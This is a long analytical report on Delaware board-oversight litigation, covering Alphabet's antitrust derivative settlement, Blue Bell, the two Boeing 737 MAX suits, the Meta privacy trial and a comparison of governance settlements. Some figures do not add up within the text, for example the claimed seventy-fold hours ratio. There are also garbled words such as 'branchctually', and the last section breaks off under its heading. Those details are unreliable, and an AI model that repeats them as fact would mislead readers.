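*Declaration of Geoffrey M. Johnson* (Johnson, 2025) reports that Scott+Scott spent about 37,500 hours on the case, worth $34.3 million at the firm's normal rates. Almost half of those hours, worth $12.3 million, went to material from other lawsuits. Another $7.3 million went to drafting the complaints. The inspection demands and the records they produced took only 253 hours, worth less than 1% of the total.

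Johnson argued that the firm could not have met Delaware's requirement for specific facts without the antitrust record, and that its staff had found testimony there about what directors knew. The record was useful for proving that Google broke the law. But an oversight claim depends mainly on what information reached the directors and how they responded, and the board's own papers are the natural place to look for that. The lawyers spent about seventy times as many hours on the other lawsuits as on the inspection demands.

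The $80 million request was 2.3 times the firm's normal charges, and the award was about 8% above them. That fits Lin's July warning that she would base the fee on work done, not on a share of the $500 million. The award could also reflect a larger bonus on fewer hours, if she gave little credit for time spent reading evidence from other cases. Either way, the result weakens the incentive to attach a large spending pledge to a settlement to justify a large fee. The lawyers still earned more than their normal charges on a case they never had to argue at the dismissal stage.

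Lin entered final judgment on October 22, 2025. The court kept jurisdiction over how the settlement is interpreted, carried out and enforced, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025). The two pension funds can therefore return to the court without filing a new suit if Alphabet breaks its promises.

That power is useful only if someone notices a breach. The settlement requires Alphabet to keep records of how it carries out the terms, but not to share them with Lin, the funds or the public. Scott+Scott told the court that central tracking of the $500 million would allow "external oversight", but no term requires Alphabet to publish a running total. The agreement is weaker here than the 2020 one, which at least required a summary in Google's diversity report. The funds' lawyers must also return or destroy Alphabet's confidential documents,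 as their predecessors had to.

### The new committee's first year

Alphabet's board adopted the committee's charter on the day Lin entered judgment. Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* page lists Roger Ferguson as chair and Marty Chávez and Robin Washington as the other members. Ferguson had served on the special litigation committee in the harassment case, and he and Washington were defendants in the antitrust suit.

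Under its charter, the committee oversees Alphabet's main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks and its compliance with the law. It can investigate any matter it thinks necessary, with full access to the company's records and staff, and can hire its own lawyers and advisers at Alphabet's expense. Managers responsible for risk and compliance may contact it directly at any time. All its members must be independent under the stock exchange's rules, although the board can remove them at any time.

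The new committee's duties are looser than its powers. Many of them, including monitoring compliance programmes and reporting to the full board, apply only "as necessary or appropriate", whereas the 2020 settlement required the old committee to report to the board on compliance every quarter. The new committee must meet at least four times a year, which is no more than the number of extra compliance meetings Alphabet had already promised in 2020. It has no responsibility for risks that the full board or another committee oversees directly, which matters when working out which directors are responsible for AI.

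According to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the committee, which was created in late October, met once in 2025. The same three directors make up the Audit Committee, which Ferguson also chairs and which met thirteen times that year. Washington also chairs the compensation committee. The shareholders had fought for a separate committee because finance was drawing directors' attention away from compliance. Compliance now has its own meetings, charter and minutes, but the same three directors oversee it on top of their existing committee work.

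Kent Walker, Alphabet's chief legal officer, co-chairs the management-level Trust and Compliance Council. He also oversees the company's legal, risk and compliance teams, so the council can act quickly on what those teams find but is not an independent check on them.

By the end of March 2027, or a few weeks later if the period runs from the final judgment, the board committee must receive a report on how Alphabet has carried out the board-level reforms. Alphabet does not have to publish the report. A shareholder who wanted to know what the directors had learned would probably have to demand to inspect the committee's minutes.

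## Delaware rulings on boards that missed safety and other risks

Board minutes have been decisive in several of Delaware's leading oversight cases. Courts have let claims proceed when the minutes contained almost nothing about a danger central to the company's business, and dismissed claims when the records covered it extensively. The suit involving Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, is the main example of a claim that proceeded. In Boeing's case, the same judge let shareholders sue the directors in 2021 and dismissed a second suit in 2026.

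### Listeria at Blue Bell

In early 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries gave eight people listeria infections, three of whom died. The company recalled everything it made, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. It then ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment that diluted its existing shareholders. One shareholder, Jack Marchand, sued the directors and two executives on Blue Bell's behalf.

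Marchand had obtained the board's minutes through an inspection demand. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) compared those minutes with what managers knew at the time. Inspectors had been finding problems since 2009, such as condensation dripping into cartons about to be filled. Tests found listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014.

As far as the minutes show, the directors heard none of this. They did hear good news, including that an outside sanitation audit "went well". On February 19, 2015, six days after Blue Bell learned that Texas health officials had found listeria in its products, the board met but did not discuss the listeria. The directors first discussed the problem two days after the first recall, and they left the response to management.

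The Court of Chancery dismissed Marchand's suit. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, an outside laboratory tested its plants, and managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The court therefore thought Marchand was complaining that the company's controls had worked badly, not that it had none.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision. Strine reasoned that the manual and the tests were management's controls, and that the directors also had to try to get information about food safety themselves. Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report problems. The directors argued that managers kept them informed about "operational issues". Strine answered that managers do this at every company, so if that were enough, the duty of oversight would be a "chimera".

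Strine called food safety "essential and mission critical" for Blue Bell. Lawyers now use "mission-critical risk" for a risk so central to a company's business that courts expect the board itself to monitor it. Food safety was clearly such a risk for Blue Bell, which sold little except ice cream, because contaminated ice cream can kill people. The ruling requires little of directors. Strine stressed that he was judging only whether the board had tried to create a monitoring system, not how well the system worked.

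Strine also revived the claims against the two executives, because he disagreed with the lower court about one director's independence. Directors at Blue Bell held unequal numbers of votes, and the lower court had found Marchand one vote short of showing that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue the executives. W.J. Rankin, a former finance chief who owed his career to the chief executive's family, held the deciding vote. He had once voted against the chief executive on a governance question, but Strine thought that deciding whether to sue someone was a much harder test of independence.

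### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both cases, software designed to push the plane's nose down activated repeatedly because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing later estimated the crisis cost it more than $22 billion.

Two public pension funds, from New York and Colorado, sued on Boeing's behalf. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Vice Chancellor Zurn (2021) let the claim against the directors proceed on both branches of the oversight test. She had to accept the shareholders' specific allegations as true. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) explains that one branchctually covered the period before the first crash, when the directors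 had allegedly set up no system for overseeing aircraft safety, and the other covered the period between the crashes, when they allegedly ignored warnings.

The facts the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted about the earlier period resemble those at Blue Bell. Boeing's board had five committees, and none was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general but never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX between the plane's development and its grounding. Safety was not a regular item at board meetings. Employees could raise safety concerns with an internal review body, but that body had no way to pass them to the board. In 2018 a senior manager at the 737 factory warned colleagues that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane", and the directors never heard about the warning.

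Unlike Blue Bell, Boeing had several lines of business, including defence. Commercial aircraft brought in about 62% of its revenue in 2017. Zurn still treated aircraft safety as mission-critical, so a risk can count as mission-critical even if the company does not depend on a single product.

After the first crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, waited a week before contacting the board. When the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had not told pilots about the software, he told the directors the article was "categorically false" and blamed the flight crew. The board first met 25 days after the crash, on an "optional" phone call at which no one took minutes. At its December meeting it set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash and other matters. On February 25, 2019, thirteen days before the second crash, the directors decided to delay any investigation of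 their own until regulators had finished theirs.

The directors could argue that they had relied on Muilenburg, who kept telling them the plane was safe. But by then a federal regulator had publicly declared an "unsafe condition", and newspapers were contradicting his account. One director, David Calhoun, also hurt their defense by later telling reporters that the board had met "very, very quickly" after the first crash and had considered grounding the fleet. Both statements were false, according to the court's account, and they suggest that Calhoun knew what a diligent board would have done.

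Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to decide whether to sue them. She also dismissed a claim over the board's decision to let Muilenburg keep unvested stock worth about $38.6 million when he left.

The parties settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, which went to Boeing and which the directors' insurers reportedly paid. That is about 1% of what Boeing estimated it had lost, but Alphabet received nothing at all from its settlements of 2020 and 2025. The governance terms covered five points:

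- a board committee of independent directors to oversee aerospace safety;
- a safety organisation within the company, reporting to that committee and to the chief engineer;
- regular safety reports to the committee and the full board;
- at least three directors with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety;
- different people as chief executive and chair of the board.

Boeing had already adopted some of these reforms. It created the committee and the safety organisation in August and September 2019 and removed Muilenburg as chairman that October. As with Alphabet's agreements, the settlement partly turned existing reforms into binding promises.

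### The door-plug blowout

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. Boeing factory workers had removed four bolts from the panel to replace faulty rivets, and nobody had put the bolts back. The workers had also closed the panel without an inspection or any record that they had opened it.

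Three public pension funds from Oklahoma and Ohio sued 25 current and former Boeing directors and officers, arguing that the board had ignored "dozens" of red flags. Some observers wondered whether the court would treat Boeing more harshly the second time. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) described the theory that a company that reforms after misconduct and then fails again should face stiffer liability.

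Instead, the same judge dismissed the whole suit on August 13, 2026. The judge was by then a justice of the Delaware Supreme Court but sat in the lower court for this case. Zurn (2026) wrote in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that the funds had themselves described "a board that was attentive to safety".

By then Boeing's directors were discussing aircraft safety at every board meeting. The safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It received reports on current risks, recent incidents, the development of the company's safety system and matters needing special attention. The audit committee received a separate report on compliance risks each year.

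The funds obtained these reports through inspection demands and recited them over 95 pages of their complaint, treating almost every mention of a manufacturing problem as a red flag. Zurn wrote that this risked turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". She held that a red flag must show directors that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, and must make the need for action so clear that ignoring it implies they consciously disregarded their duties. It must also concern something similar to what later went wrong.

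She rejected the alleged red flags for four reasons. First, some concerned business risks. Boeing's workforce was inexperienced after the pandemic, a supplier kept delivering defective parts, and workers were doing some jobs out of sequence. These conditions make mistakes more likely, but they are not violations of law.

Other warnings had not clearly reached the board. The funds alleged that directors knew employees were failing to keep required records when they removed parts, as happened with the door plug. The annual compliance reports mentioned investigation letters and formal notices from the Federal Aviation Administration, but the funds could not show that the directors knew what those notices were about. The funds had inferred the subject from a plea agreement Boeing signed after the blowout.

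A third group of warnings concerned employees certifying manufacturing steps incorrectly, which Boeing called noncompliant stamping. Managers told the directors in 2022 that they had analysed the causes, introduced mandatory training and simplified work instructions. In 2023 they reported that the problem was no better than in 2021. Zurn saw this as a continuing risk that management was working on, not a warning that the board needed to step in.

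Finally, some warnings concerned debris left inside aircraft, unapproved parts, poor control of tools and retaliation against staff who inspected planes on the regulator's behalf. All of these can make aircraft unsafe, but the funds did not allege that any of them had contributed to the blowout.

The funds also argued that the board had knowingly approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. They modelled this argument on the case against Massey Energy, whose chief executive had allegedly put miners at risk to save money. Zurn found no comparable defiance of the law. Boeing's records showed managers postponing a production target by months because of problems with staffing, quality and supplies.

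A federal court in Virginia had let related securities claims against the directors proceed. Zurn gave this little weight, because those claims concerned what Boeing had told investors about its safety oversight, not the oversight itself. The federal order also did not explain why the court thought the directors might have acted dishonestly.

### The two Boeing records compared

| | Before and after the 2018 crash | Before and after the 2024 blowout |
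| --- | --- | --- |
| Board committee for aircraft safety | None | Aerospace Safety Committee |
| Place on the board's agenda | No regular item | Every meeting |
| Management's reports | Occasional, mostly on the business effects of safety problems | Regular reports on risks, incidents and repairs |
| Employees' safety complaints | No route to the board | Regular updates on the confidential reporting programme |
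| Closest warning | A fatal crash, with the same cause as the next one | Regulators' notices on an unspecified subject, and reports of incorrect certification |
| Response to that warning | Postponed any investigation | Management retrained staff and changed procedures, with little improvement |
| First meeting after the accident | An optional call 25 days later | The safety committee met within a day |
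| Deaths | 189, then 157 in the second crash | None |

The first four rows show why the second group of shareholders could not argue that the board had no system. Most of that system came from the reforms that followed the crashes, and the first settlement made those reforms binding. The first group's success therefore helped the directors defeat the second suit.

The difference between the closest warnings matters more for the claim that directors ignored red flags. By late 2018 a plane had crashed, and public reports had linked the crash to a particular piece of software. Before 2024, the directors received no report that workers were leaving bolts out of door plugs. Zurn required only a warning about something similar. Most claims would be impossible if a court required a warning about the exact problem.

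The missing removal records come closest to meeting that requirement. Boeing's directors knew that regulators had taken formal action against the company, and they could have asked why. Seven months earlier, Chancellor McCormick had expected eXp's directors to follow up in this way, although the warning they received was far more specific than the general references to notices in Boeing's long reports. Even allowing for that difference, Zurn's approach seems more forgiving of directors who do not follow up.

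The number of deaths should matter less than it might seem, because the harm from an accident does not show what directors knew beforehand. Still, *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, by Yim, Cohen and colleagues at the law firm Fried Frank, lists the minor injuries among the facts that distinguish the 2026 case from those that survived motions to dismiss. The lawyers also cite the board's long effort to overhaul safety and the lack of evidence that it deliberately chose to break the law or delay compliance.

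### Legal risk and business risk

Blue Bell and Boeing were subject to detailed safety laws. Shareholders have had much less success in court when a company lost money without breaking the law.

After the 2008 financial crisis, shareholders sued the directors of Citigroup, which had lost billions of dollars on investments tied to risky home loans. The shareholders argued that the directors should have seen the losses coming as the mortgage market worsened. As Strine later noted, they did not dispute that the bank had procedures for monitoring risk.

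Chancellor William Chandler dismissed that claim in 2009. He wrote, in a passage Zurn quotes, that it is "almost impossible" for a court to tell in hindsight whether directors judged a risk correctly. If shareholders could sue over a failure to monitor business risk, judges would review the decisions that the business judgment rule is supposed to protect.

A claim that directors allowed the company to break the law avoids much of this difficulty. Directors have discretion over how much mortgage risk to take, but not over whether the company obeys the law. A judge can therefore ask whether they knew of a violation and let it continue, without deciding how much risk was sensible. The Citigroup shareholders could not identify any such violation behind the mortgage losses.

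The 2022 case over SolarWinds, a software company, raised the same distinction, but here outsiders had committed the crime. Hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to the company's software, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them. Cybersecurity was central to the business because its products ran inside customers' networks. But the shareholders could not identify a law that required particular protections and that SolarWinds had broken. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock held that, without such a law, how much effort to put into stopping criminals is a matter of business risk. He dismissed the suit, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2023.

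A board should have some way of hearing about mission-critical risks, even those that are not legal risks. But directors who hear about a risk and respond poorly are unlikely to be liable unless they also knew that the company was breaking the law.

Glasscock wrote that no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, but that he could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors' bad faith would justify it. Zurn quoted that remark in 2026 and mentioned no later case that had imposed such liability. She also quoted a 2023 opinion describing business risks as "shades of gray" and legal compliance risks as "black and white".

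The scope of the red-flag test is also somewhat uncertain because opinions word it differently. Zurn cites a 2024 opinion that requires warnings of obvious legal violations and a 2023 opinion that also accepts warnings that a company is "otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", meaning a severe loss or disaster. Read literally, the 2023 wording could cover a looming catastrophe that broke no law, although Zurn's opinion does not name a shareholder who has won on that basis.

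Other recent rulings have been more favorable to shareholders, but they concerned legal compliance. In September 2025, the Court of Chancery let oversight claims over the drug company Teligent proceed, Bonadurer reports in *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*.

A case over Regions Bank the same year went further. As Yim and colleagues explain, McCormick accepted a disgruntled former executive's complaint as a red flag and held that several weak warnings might together amount to a red flag. The directors had not ignored the bank's illegal practices, but they let them continue for a year and a half while the bank planned how to replace the income it would lose by ending them. McCormick found that this delay could suggest bad faith. Her ruling broadened what counts as a warning and as an inadequate response, but the underlying risk was still a violation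 of law.

### Paperwork and judicial restraint

One criticism of the doctrine is that it now rewards paperwork. The stamping reports are good evidence for this view. Boeing's directors read in them that a compliance problem had not improved in two years, but they faced no serious threat of liability because the reports also included plans and training programmes. After the blowout, regulators found 97 alleged instances of noncompliance, and federal accident investigators blamed "systemic" problems in production.

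Law firms' advice to boards adds to the suspicion. After the 2021 ruling, the law firm Weil Gotshal stressed the importance of overseeing mission-critical safety risks, then described documenting that oversight for shareholders' inspection demands as "perhaps even more important for litigation purposes" (*Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). Debevoise called the second ruling a "practical roadmap" and advised boards to keep records of how they engaged with risks (*Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims*, 2026). Wachtell, quoted in *Duty of Oversight*, described good-faith oversight, "appropriately documented", as a "bulwark" against liability. The firms meant this as practical guidance for the companies and boards they advise, but a board could follow much of it without making anything safer.

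Defenders of the doctrine can answer that Boeing's records described real decisions. The board authorised a $100 million investment to support the struggling supplier, and management slowed production when problems arose. Zurn agreed with the defendants that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Defenders can also argue that punishing directors for bad news in their reports would give them a reason to ask for fewer reports, which would make disasters like Blue Bell's more likely.

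The wider concern is whether directors or judges should run companies. If judges could hold directors liable because a safety programme worked too slowly, they would need to decide how fast it should have worked and how much production the company should have given up for it. Nelles and colleagues, who defended Boeing, welcomed the ruling as confirmation that courts will not second-guess such judgments when directors make them in good faith. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) points out that other states are competing with Delaware by urging companies to move their incorporation. Zurn did not mention this competition in her opinion, but it gives companies unhappy with broader liability an alternative to Delaware.

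Both sides have a point, because the present test works well against boards that do nothing but poorly against boards that make only a token effort. Zurn remarked that directors escape liability if they believed they were "reasonably performing their duties", which makes the second kind of failure especially hard to prove. Under the eXp and Regions Bank rulings, shareholders can try to prove it, without asking a judge to redesign a safety programme, by looking for signs that a response was only for show or that directors knowingly let illegal conduct continue because stopping it would cost money. Boeing's critics had no such evidence about the stamping problem, only two years of effort that had not worked. Delaware's courts have yet to settle how many more years of the same reports a board could accept before a judge inferred that it had stopped trying.

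## The trial of Meta's directors over privacy

Meta, the owner of Facebook, is a closer match for Alphabet than Boeing is. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, holds most of the votes, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin do together at Alphabet. Boeing has no controlling founder, so its cases do not show whether an oversight claim can succeed against directors whom one shareholder can replace. In July 2025 Zuckerberg and ten other current and former directors and officers went on trial in Delaware over Facebook's handling of users' data, but they settled on the morning of the second day.

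### The 2012 order and the $5 billion penalty

In July 2012 Facebook settled allegations by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about its privacy practices. The resulting order required Facebook to get users' permission before sharing their data. According to the FTC, the company began breaking the order within four months. It removed a disclosure telling users that their friends' apps could collect information they shared with those friends, but let the apps keep collecting it, Daily Maverick reported.

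In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had paid an app developer for Facebook users' personal data. PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for $190 million over privacy failures* puts the number of people affected at about 87 million. The FTC announced an investigation that month.

Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay the FTC $5 billion. It also accepted a new twenty-year order that required a privacy committee on its board, according to The D&O Diary's *Court Denies Dismissal Motion in Facebook User Data Privacy Derivative Suit* (2023). It paid the US securities regulator another $100 million to settle allegations that it had misled investors about the risk of data misuse.

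The first shareholder, Karen Sbriglio, filed a derivative suit in April 2018. Several pension funds followed, including the one for California's teachers. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency of the Action, Proposed Settlement of the Action* (2025) sets out their claims, all of which the defendants denied:

- Directors and officers had failed to make Facebook comply with the 2012 order.
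- Seven directors, including Zuckerberg, had breached their duties by approving the $5 billion payment.
- Zuckerberg had sold stock while he had inside information.

By the time of the trial, the shareholders wanted the defendants to repay Meta about $8 billion for fines, settlements and legal costs.

### Why the case survived dismissal

Three of the shareholders had to go to trial to see Facebook's records. They won in 2019, and the company gave them 33,888 pages, about eighteen times as many as Alphabet's shareholders had when they wrote their harassment complaint. The final complaint in the Facebook case was 412 pages long.

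Vice Chancellor Travis Laster let most of the case proceed in May 2023. According to SecurityWeek's *Delaware Judge Refuses to Dismiss Facebook Shareholder Suit Over User Data Privacy*, he said the complaint described directors who knew about the lawbreaking and "either affirmatively went along with it or consciously disregarded it". He also found reasonable doubt that a majority of the relevant directors would confront Zuckerberg, because many had close personal and business ties to him, so asking the board to sue would have been futile. He dismissed the insider trading claim against everyone except Zuckerberg.

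Two years earlier, the Delaware Supreme Court had reached the opposite result in the suit over Facebook's abandoned share plan, finding that Peter Thiel's friendship with Zuckerberg was not enough to disqualify him. The results probably differed mainly because the privacy suit alleged lawbreaking. The directors in that case could themselves be liable for knowingly allowing violations, whereas the pension fund in the share plan case made no such accusation and so had to rely heavily on the directors' closeness to Zuckerberg.

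The 2012 order made that accusation much easier to plead. Deciding how much data to collect and whom to share it with is often a business judgment. But once an order restricted Facebook's data sharing, breaking the restriction violated the law, and a board that had seen the order could hardly claim not to know what it required. The law professor Carliss Chatman thought the FTC's fine may also have been crucial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Trial Over Cambridge Analytica Scandal Tests Chancery Court*. The fine gave the shareholders a large loss to recover and a regulator's view that Facebook had broken the order. Alphabet's shareholders also relied on an FTC order in their claim over the Google+ bug, but regulators never fined the company over it.

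Chatman suggested that the fame of Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, had also helped, because the public assumes that leaders so closely identified with a brand are personally involved in its decisions. Their fame may explain some of the attention the case received, but it is a weaker legal argument because a shareholder still has to show what a famous executive knew.

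### The claim that the board overpaid

Unlike an oversight claim, the shareholders' claim about the $5 billion payment alleged that the directors had deliberately paid the FTC more than necessary so that it would not hold Zuckerberg personally liable. If that was true, the directors used the company's money to protect its founder, and the business judgment rule would not protect such a decision.

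For this claim, the shareholders would have had to show why the directors approved the payment and what the FTC would have accepted without protection for Zuckerberg. The second point is particularly hard to prove because no such deal was made. The shareholders did not have to prove that anyone had ignored a warning.

The directors argued, plausibly, that the settlement had let Facebook move on and thrive, and that protecting Zuckerberg's reputation was good for the company. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials*, the court heard testimony that directors considered Zuckerberg essential to the business and had seen no indication that he was personally involved in the Cambridge Analytica failures. If the board honestly believed this, it would not have acted in bad faith even if it paid too much to settle.

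### One day of testimony

The shareholders' lawyers obtained more than 1.7 million documents and questioned 27 witnesses before trial. They asked the court to penalise Sandberg and another director, Jeffrey Zients, for failing to preserve evidence, and the court partly agreed. Scott+Scott, one of the shareholders' law firms, describes this in its *Case Study* as a successful motion against Sandberg over the "knowing destruction" of emails.

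Layn Phillips, who also mediated Alphabet's antitrust settlement, held four full-day sessions with the parties between November 2024 and June 2025. None produced a deal, and an eight-day trial opened before Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick on July 16.

On the first day, the shareholders' privacy expert, Neil Richards, described "gaps and weaknesses" in Facebook's programme. Under cross-examination he acknowledged that he could not say whether the company had violated the 2012 order, according to BusinessWorld's *Trial begins as Meta investors try to recoup $8 billion*. His answer exposed a weakness in the shareholders' case. The alleged violation had helped them survive dismissal, when the judge had to assume it was true, but at trial they had to prove it. They could have tried to do so through other witnesses and documents.

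The next morning the two sides accepted a proposal from the mediator, and McCormick adjourned the trial. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist on Meta's board, was due to testify that day. Fast Company Middle East reported that Zuckerberg was expected the following Monday and Sandberg on the Wednesday.

Neither side explained the timing, but both had reasons to avoid a verdict. Settling spared the defendants days of public questioning and the risk of an enormous judgment, while the shareholders no longer risked losing on a type of claim that had never succeeded at trial. Insurance may also have mattered, because directors' policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing once a court has finally established it. A finding of bad faith could therefore have let the insurers refuse to pay.

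### The money and the governance terms

The settlement amount stayed secret until November 20, 2025, when the parties filed their *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement, Compromise, and Release* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2025). The directors' insurers would pay Meta $190 million, and the lawyers' fees would come out of that amount. The defendants admitted no wrongdoing. The payment was about 2.4% of the $8 billion claim, or just under 3% if the claim was for "at least $7 billion", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

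The court approved the settlement on April 7, 2026. Verus' *$190M Meta Settlement Signals New Era of Board Accountability in Data Privacy* reports a fee award of about $53.6 million, plus $4.4 million in expenses, which would leave Meta with about $132 million. That is a significant sum for the company, but the defendants did not have to pay any of it themselves, so the settlement is unlikely to worry other directors much.

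Meta's *Corporate Governance Enhancements* (2025) lists four changes, which the company had to make within 90 business days of the settlement taking effect:

- **Whistleblowing.** Meta would tell staff more explicitly that they can report privacy violations, and a board committee would receive summaries of the privacy issues raised through its hotline every quarter.
- **Directors' conduct.** Directors would get their own code covering conflicts of interest, confidentiality and compliance with the law.
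- **Conflicts of interest.** Zuckerberg would lose his authority to decide whether a director's business relationships create a conflict. The lead independent director would normally make that assessment.
- **Stock sales.** The chief legal officer would have to approve executives' scheduled selling plans, and executives could change or end a plan early only once a year.

Only the third change takes any power away from Zuckerberg. It leaves a gap, because the chief legal officer, a Meta executive, first decides whether a relationship needs assessing.

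The list sets no minimum period for these changes. The changes are also modest compared with the FTC's 2019 order, which had already required Meta's board to have a privacy committee. Meta agreed that the suit was "a significant factor" in its appointment of several new independent directors since 2018. That statement, like Alphabet's similar one in 2020, is weak evidence of what the suit achieved.

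### No ruling on what the directors did

McCormick never ruled on whether the directors had breached their duties, because she could approve the settlement without doing so. Columbia law professor Eric Talley said in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* that the deal had prevented a potential landmark ruling, and that directors and their lawyers still did not know how exposed they were. Jason Kint, who runs a trade group for online publishers, called the settlement "a missed opportunity for public accountability".

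In Scott+Scott's *$190M Settlement Secured in Case Against Meta*, however, David Scott, managing partner of the firm, which represented the shareholders, said the case had sent a message that "even the most powerful directors and officers" must take oversight seriously. The case showed that such people can face years of evidence-gathering and a public trial, but not that they would lose.

The Delaware Supreme Court revived the case against Blue Bell's directors in 2019, and it was tried in full in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called it the first oversight trial to finish. The article predicted that the directors would very probably win, although several days of testimony had raised doubts about the company's system for reporting red flags to the board.

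### Zuckerberg's control after the settlement

Zuckerberg's voting majority did not stop the suit, and his ties to other directors helped the shareholders show that the board could not judge him fairly. This is encouraging for Alphabet's shareholders, but they would have to show similar ties between its directors and its founders.

The settlement left Zuckerberg's majority intact, and he still held 60.6% of the votes in October 2026, according to Dina's *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (2026). Shareholders sued that month over a new plan to give every investor one non-voting share for each share they own. They say the terms would let Zuckerberg sell about $23.8 billion of stock at once and keep his majority, and they accuse him of having "bullied" the directors who negotiated the plan. Meta responds that a committee of independent directors recommended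 the plan and the board approved it unanimously. The company has agreed not to issue the shares while the case is pending, and the trial is due in April 2027, according to Scott's *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta Can Shield Zuckerberg's Voting Power* (2026). The suit is a class action over shareholders' own rights, but it shows that the privacy settlement did not end the dispute over founder control.

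A controlling founder may also be able to change which state's law governs later suits. Insurance Journal reported that Meta was considering leaving Delaware, as Tesla had done after McCormick rejected Elon Musk's pay package. Such departures led Delaware to overhaul its corporate law four months before the Meta trial. The panel that drafted the changes included former judges working at law firms with links to Musk and Zuckerberg.

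### Whether oversight claims have grown too large

Yehonatan Shiman argued on CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026 that the Caremark claim has become "oversized". His post began with the Meta trial and its $8 billion demand. The case gives his view some support. It took almost eight years from the first complaint to the court's approval, the shareholders sought more than most directors could ever pay, and the case ended without a finding on whether the defendants had done anything wrong.

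One reply is that the claim was large because Facebook's loss was large. The legal standard had not become easier to meet. Three weeks before Shiman's post appeared, a Delaware judge dismissed the second Boeing suit because the directors' failings did not amount to bad faith. Meta also recovered only a tiny fraction of what it had lost.

Robert Rhee, writing on the same blog in October, treats a knowing violation of the law and a failure of oversight as separate forms of bad faith. By that division, much of the Meta case concerned deliberate disloyalty rather than oversight. The shareholders alleged that some directors had gone along with lawbreaking and that some had overpaid a regulator to protect the founder. Claims of deliberate disloyalty have never depended on the Caremark test. Lawyers and reporters nevertheless called the whole case a Caremark trial, which makes the oversight doctrine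 look broader than the courts have made it.

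## How much governance settlements change

Google and Alphabet have settled three derivative suits, each time pledging to spend the company's own money. The table compares those settlements with the ones at Boeing and Meta, and with two others over workplace misconduct, at Pinterest and at L Brands, then the owner of Victoria's Secret.

| Case and year of agreement | Trigger | Stage reached | Cash paid to the company | Spending pledge | Main governance terms | Duration | Lawyers' fees |
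| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, pharmacy advertising (2014) | $500 million forfeited to the US government | Probably past a motion to dismiss | None reported | $250 million over 5 years | Programme against rogue online pharmacies | 5 years | $9.9 million sought |
| Alphabet, executive misconduct (2020) | Press report and staff walkout | No ruling on dismissal | None | $310 million over up to 10 years | New committee duties, severance limits, advisory council | At least 5 years | Up to $40.3 million |
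| L Brands, harassment (2021) | Press reports about its founder and a senior executive | Paused for a special committee's investigation | None | $90 million over at least 5 years | Harassment policies, complaints procedure, diversity council | At least 5 years of funding | $21 million |
| Boeing, 737 MAX crashes (2021) | Two fatal crashes | Past a motion to dismiss | $237.5 million | None | Safety committee, safety organisation, directors with technical expertise | — | — |
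| Pinterest, discrimination (2021) | Former employees' public complaints | Settled about a year after the first suit | None | $50 million budget over 10 years | Audits reported to the board, pay transparency, limits on secrecy agreements | 10 years | $5 million, half of it paid later |
| Alphabet, antitrust (2025) | Government antitrust cases | No ruling on dismissal | None | $500 million over up to 10 years | Risk and compliance committee, central compliance function | At least 4 years | $37 million |
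| Meta, privacy (2025) | Cambridge Analytica scandal and $5 billion federal penalty | Second day of trial | $190 million | None | Directors' code, checks on conflicts of interest, whistleblowing reports | No minimum | $58 million, out of the cash |

All these companies were in public trouble before their shareholders sued, and no judge made findings about what the directors had done. Only Boeing and Meta received substantial cash, a combined $427.5 million before legal fees, which the directors' insurers reportedly paid. The five spending pledges total $1.2 billion, nearly three times as much, but that was the companies' own money.

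Rankings of the largest derivative settlements tend to mix money paid to the company with money the company must spend. In 2017, 21st Century Fox settled a derivative suit over sexual harassment at Fox News for $90 million, which the defendants' insurers were to pay to the company, Fortune (2017) reported. The D&O Diary gave the L Brands settlement the same nominal value and put it level with the twelfth-largest derivative settlement ever, although L Brands had to spend the money rather than receive it.

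### L Brands and Pinterest

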